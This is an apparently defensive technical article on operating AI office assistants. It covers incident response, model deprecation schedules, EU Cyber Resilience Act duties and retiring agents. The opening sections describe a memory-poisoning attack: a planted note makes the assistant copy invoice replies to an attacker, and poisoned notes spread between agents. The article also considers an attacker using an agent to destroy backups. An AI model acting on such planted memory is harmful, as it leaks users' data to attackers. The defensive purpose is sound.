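Stopping the assistant does not cancel its credentials. Suppose the assistant receives a 15-minute mail token at 14:00 and passes it to a scheduling service. If the company stops the assistant at 14:04, the scheduling service can keep sending mail for another 11 minutes. Revoking the token without stopping the assistant is not enough either, because the file store may already have accepted a request to export a folder, and the assistant can continue with any other credentials it has.

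Revoking an assistant's token may also take effect late, because some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without asking the authorisation server whether it is still valid. The company then has to block the assistant at the service or gateway, or wait for the token to expire. OpenAI advises responders to verify that work already handed to other services has stopped.

Neither step retrieves the five emails already sent. The company still has to find out what they contained, warn the affected suppliers, and look for lasting changes such as forwarding rules or public links.

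### Cleaning the memory

Reinstalling the signed software replaces the model, the harness and the procedure *U*, but not the assistant's memory *M*, which is stored separately so that it survives updates. A freshly installed assistant would still read note 8841 and send the attacker a copy of the next invoice reply. Every file hash was correct throughout the incident.

Restarting in a new container may not help either. In one of the systems Eykholt and colleagues tested, data from earlier sessions was still there when a new container started.

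The latest backup of the memory, from Wednesday night, contains the poisoned note (note 8841), so the company needs the one from Sunday night. It can work this out only if the log records that the note came from a contract the assistant opened on Monday.

Deleting only note 8841 would be quicker, but the assistant may have used it to write others, such as a summary of how the accounts department handles invoices. Every note written during a task that read note 8841 is suspect, and so is every note written during a task that read one of those. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes an automatic way to weaken poisoned memories while keeping good ones, but acknowledges that the two are deeply entangled. Restoring the whole memory and adding back later notes after review is slower but safer.

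The company must also quarantine the contract, or the assistant may read it again when it returns to service. If several assistants share notes, all of them need cleaning before any of them reconnects, since one that still has the poisoned note could copy it to the others. The assistant's account should have no access to the backups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, in case an attacker uses the agent to destroy the means of recovery.

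### Testing and resuming

In the sandbox, the restored assistant reads the contract and then answers invoice questions. The test fails if the assistant saves the false address or adds it to a message. Twenty runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 14%, so the company also needs a fixed rule. For example, the mail gateway could hold any message to someone who was not already in the conversation and show the employee that address separately.

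Some incident response can be automatic. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own working loop. This can be fast, but malicious text that has misled the agent might also distort how it responds to the incident. The controls for stopping the agent and revoking its access should therefore work without its cooperation. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to well-defined containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or unclear incidents to human judgement.

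OpenAI also advises companies to decide in advance who responds to an incident and what must happen before an agent resumes work, and to hold drills before giving it broad autonomy. A drill can reveal, for instance, that the employee on call at night can stop the agent but has no permission to revoke its access tokens.

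## Support periods, legal duties and retirement

An AI office assistant that nobody maintains will eventually stop working, even if it is never attacked, because the provider will switch off its model. Most hosted models last between one and two and a half years, while a server can run for ten. The European Union now requires makers of many digital products to support them for at least five years, which is longer than most hosted models last but only half as long as a server can run.

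### How long hosted models last

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates of Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar list. The lifetimes in this table run from the date in each model's name, which can be a few weeks before its release.

| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
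| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

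Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and it gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but previews may get as little as two weeks, and it can shorten the notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining why.

For its current models, Anthropic usually gives only the earliest possible retirement date. For Haiku 4.5 that date was October 15, 2026, and the model was still running in early December. Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service set separate schedules, so customers of the same model can lose access to it on different days. Anthropic emails customers who use its interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

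Vendors also retire the services around a model. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, and for its stored prompts and its evaluation service. A company that relied on all three had to move its agent, its instructions and its regression tests at the same time. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own version of a model. Existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027, and their versions of GPT-4.1 stop working eight days later.

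A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server faces no such deadline. But its copy gets no better at resisting new attacks, so the company has to decide for itself when the model has become too vulnerable to keep using.

### A timeline for one assistant

Suppose the office assistant goes into service on January 4, 2027, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a new server. The model's date comes from Anthropic, and the other dates are plausible examples.

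| Date | What runs out | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | The certificate that identifies the file-search server | The assistant can't connect to it |
| October 2027 | Support for a library in the harness | The library keeps working, without security fixes |
| September 22, 2027 or later | Claude Opus 5.5 | Every request to the model fails |
| May 2031 | Support for the operating system | It keeps working, without security fixes |
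| January 2034 | The server maker's firmware updates | The server keeps working, without security fixes |

Only an expired certificate or a retired model stops the assistant from working. A program can renew the certificate automatically without changing the assistant's behavior, so the model's retirement is the first expiry that forces the company to change how the assistant behaves and test it again. If each model lasts a year after adoption, the company will change models six times before the server's support ends.

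The other expiries are easier to miss because nothing breaks, as with the Secure Boot certificates. The company should list them in the assistant's bill of materials, with a named person responsible for each. A program can read shutdown dates from OpenAI's list of models every night.

Sixty days is a short time to change a model. If regression tests and replays take two weeks, the trial with a small group four weeks, and the move to all employees one week, the company has 11 days left to deal with anything that goes wrong. It would do better to start testing when a suitable successor appears than to wait for notice.

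The choice of successor also affects how soon customers must move again. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation platform Make warned customers that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 would fail, and suggested Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic may retire Sonnet 4.6 as early as February 17, 2027, so customers who followed that advice might have to move again after eight months. Anthropic now recommends the newer Sonnet 5.5.

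Requests that worked with an old model can also fail with a new one. Anthropic has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's choices are, from the latest version of its interface, so a harness that sends it there gets an error. Older versions also return an error if a harness changes the setting from its default on recent models.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

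The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which range from baby monitors to computer programs. Makers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since September 11, 2026, and the main obligations apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* restated both dates in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

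The Act generally treats software that a user installs as a product, but not software used only through a web browser. A remote service can still count as part of an installed product if, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it meets three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the product's maker designed and developed the service or had someone else do so under its responsibility.

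Applied to agents, these rules would probably give the following results.

| Agent | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Assistant that employees use only in a browser | Outside, unless it supports a product's functions |
| Installed assistant that uses its maker's own hosted model | A product, which includes the model service |
| Installed assistant that uses another company's hosted model | A product, whose maker has to examine the model service as an outside dependency |
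| Harness that a company writes only for its own staff | Outside, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone |
| Free open-source harness that earns its publisher nothing | Not on the market, though an organisation that supports it may have lighter duties |
| Warehouse robot | A product, including its firmware and on-board model |

An assistant's legal classification doesn't match its risk very closely. An assistant in a browser and an installed one may read the same mail with the same model, but only the installed one counts as a product. Browser-based services may have duties under NIS2, the EU's security directive for important organisations and services. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the guidance leaves some cloud services exposed to overlapping duties under both laws.

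A firm that combines a harness, skills and a model into an assistant and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, and so takes on responsibility for it, even if it wrote none of the parts. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by another law firm, a manufacturer that builds in an open-source component must check it with due care but does not become responsible for the component's own compliance.

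### Five years of support

The Act requires a manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The period has to reflect how long buyers can expect to use the product, so five years may be too short for a robot built to last ten. The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) adds that the manufacturer must tell buyers when support ends. The Act also requires the manufacturer to provide free security updates, unless it agrees otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product.

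For the harness, this is much like the support that a meter's maker provides. The hosted model is harder to support this way because, if new models last about as long as recent ones, a maker that promises five years of support will have to replace the model at least three or four times. Each replacement could change how the assistant handles an email, even if the maker doesn't change the installed software.

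The Act treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", and the maker must then reassess compliance for whatever the change affects. Routine security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications. Under the guidance, though, a security update can count as one if it changes the product's purpose or brings risks that the maker did not foresee in its original assessment. Addleshaw Goddard's examples are updates that materially alter data flows or add an interface that outsiders can reach.

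These examples fit some changes to an agent. Moving to a different model provider clearly alters data flows, because it sends employees' mail to another company. A retrained model from the same provider is harder to classify, because it may respond differently to planted instructions while every connection stays the same. The maker can reduce the uncertainty by covering model replacements in its first risk assessment and including the tests each new model has to pass. A replacement that passes them would then be a foreseen change. The maker must also reconsider the support period when a modification is substantial, but the period does not automatically restart.

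The European Commission may issue more guidance, which Orrick expects could cover how the CRA fits with the EU's AI Act. The AI Act has its own cybersecurity duty, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules would cover an assistant that screens job applicants, but not normally one that only sorts mail.

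### Reporting within 24 hours

Manufacturers must now report a vulnerability in their product when they learn that attackers are exploiting it, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. Suppose a harness maker learns at 9:00 on Monday, December 7, 2026, that attackers are stealing login tokens through a flaw, and releases a fix a week later.

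| Report | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | Tuesday, December 8, 9:00 |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | Thursday, December 10, 9:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | Monday, December 28 |

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The maker files each report once, through ENISA's reporting platform, which passes it to the national response teams concerned. The reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after support ends. A maker could therefore have to report attacks on an old harness that it no longer has to repair.

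The deadlines work well for a missing check in a harness, but it is less clear how they apply when an attacker's email misleads the model. The maker may be unable to tell whether the email exploited a particular weakness or the general tendency of models to follow planted text. In the second case, there will be no complete fix to start the 14-day period, although a new filter might count as a fix.

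The reports will not immediately give users the public list of flaws that one Linux kernel developer hoped for. Thomas Murray points out that a notification does not automatically appear in the EU's public vulnerability database. Response teams may first assess it and coordinate an advisory. A company that buys an agent should therefore require the maker, by contract, to pass on such warnings directly.

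### When the maker closes

A manufacturer that goes bankrupt can't keep a promise of five years of support. The CRA requires a manufacturer that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the warning only gives users time to prepare. Their options after that depend on which part has lost support.

| Part | After its maker closes | Who could maintain it |
|---|---|---|
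| Hosted model or harness | It stops | Usually nobody, so the company has to move |
| Closed-source harness on the company's server | It runs without fixes | Someone who obtains the source code and the right to change it |
| Open-source harness or package | It runs without fixes | The company, another vendor or volunteers |
| Remote tool server | It stops, or a stranger takes over its address | Its new owner, whom the company has no reason to trust |
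| Robot firmware | It runs without fixes | Someone with both the source code and an accepted signing key |

If a robot accepts only software signed by its maker, source code alone does not help the owner after the maker closes. Before closing, the maker can release a last update that lets each owner add a public key. It can also leave the code and a spare signing key with an independent party that releases them if the maker goes bankrupt, but someone could steal the spare key. The office assistant's owner is better placed because it signs its own manifest of approved files and can approve a harness that someone else has repaired.

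Remote tool servers can fail more dangerously. If a publisher closes and lets its web address lapse, an attacker can register that address and answer the assistant's requests with new tool descriptions. A signature check protects packages that the company downloads, but a remote server's replies are usually unsigned. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that many remote servers stop working within months, so a company should expect some of the tool servers it uses to disappear. It should delete a dead server from the assistant's settings rather than keep the entry in case the server returns.

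Addleshaw Goddard explains that another manufacturer that has built the abandoned component into its own product need not report a flaw to a maintainer that no longer exists. It still has to deal with the flaw in its own product for as long as it provides support.

### Retiring the assistant

When the company replaces the office assistant, it has to dismantle the old one in a sensible order.

| Step | What the company does | What it could easily miss |
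|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the triggers | Cancels schedules, mail rules and requests from other agents, then shuts down the harness | A job that runs once a quarter |
| 2. Revoke access | Cancels tokens, keys and the access each employee delegated | Sharing links and forwarding rules that the assistant created |
| 3. Remove registry entries | Deletes the assistant from the directory, the approved list and other agents' settings | A web address that still points to a rented server |
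| 4. Preserve records | Moves the logs it has to keep into separate storage | The keys needed to decrypt them |
| 5. Erase memory and data | Deletes notes, search indexes and backups | Copies held by the model provider or other assistants |
| 6. Dispose of weights and hardware keys | Erases privately trained weights and clears the server's security chip | Old drives that a technician replaced earlier |
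| 7. Check for any response | Tries the old triggers, credentials and addresses | Programs that run only occasionally |

The company needs the registry until it has revoked access, because the registry shows which credentials the assistant had. It also has to save the required records before erasing anything. In a planned retirement, it would stop the triggers first so that the assistant can finish or cancel its current tasks, but in an emergency it would revoke credentials first.

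Official guidance on these steps is brief. The Australian Government's AI technical standard, now extended to cover agents, requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and properly remove or reuse the tools, logs and other resources that only that agent used. The additions for agents don't mention credentials by name, though an intruder would most want a live credential. An agency also has to apply the instruction about logs with care, since it may need them for an investigation or an audit.

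ETSI requires developers and operators to delete the applicable data and configuration securely and to involve data custodians, the people or organisations that control permissions for the data. For the office assistant, a custodian might be the head of records, who knows which files the law requires the company to keep. ETSI also wants secure disposal when a model or its training data changes hands, because security problems can pass from one system to the next. Memory carries the same risk, because copying the old assistant's notes into the new one may also copy an attacker's instructions.

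How a company should dispose of a model's weights depends on where they came from. It can delete a public model, since anyone can download another copy. A model trained on the company's own contracts may reproduce parts of them, so the company should erase those weights as carefully as the contracts. It can't dispose of a hosted model, because the provider holds the weights. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again one day.

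Since a drive's firmware may keep erased data, the company should encrypt the drive from the start and destroy every copy of the key when it retires the drive. It should also remove the server from its list of trusted machines, as a utility does with a discarded meter.

### Agents that nobody retired

An agent can also fall out of use without anyone deciding to retire it, for example when the employee who built it leaves. If its model is then retired, the agent may appear to have shut down because requests to the model fail. But the harness may keep starting on schedule, and its passwords and memory remain. If the harness automatically switches to a newer model, the forgotten agent starts working again with a model nobody has tested in that agent.

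Even a careful retirement can leave something behind. Suppose an agent has 12 credentials, and the company has an independent 98% chance of finding and revoking each one. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

Expiry dates limit the damage from forgotten keys. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), customers have been able to set expiry dates on project keys since September 10, 2026, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime for new keys. With a 90-day maximum, a new key stops working within 90 days of its creation, even if nobody remembers it. Keys created before the rule need a separate search.

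The final check has to last long enough to catch rare jobs. A company that watches for 30 days has only a 33% chance of seeing a forgotten job that runs every 91 days, so it should watch for at least a full quarter. During that time it can leave the assistant's old account disabled but not deleted, so that any attempt to use the account appears in the logs under a name that someone recognises.
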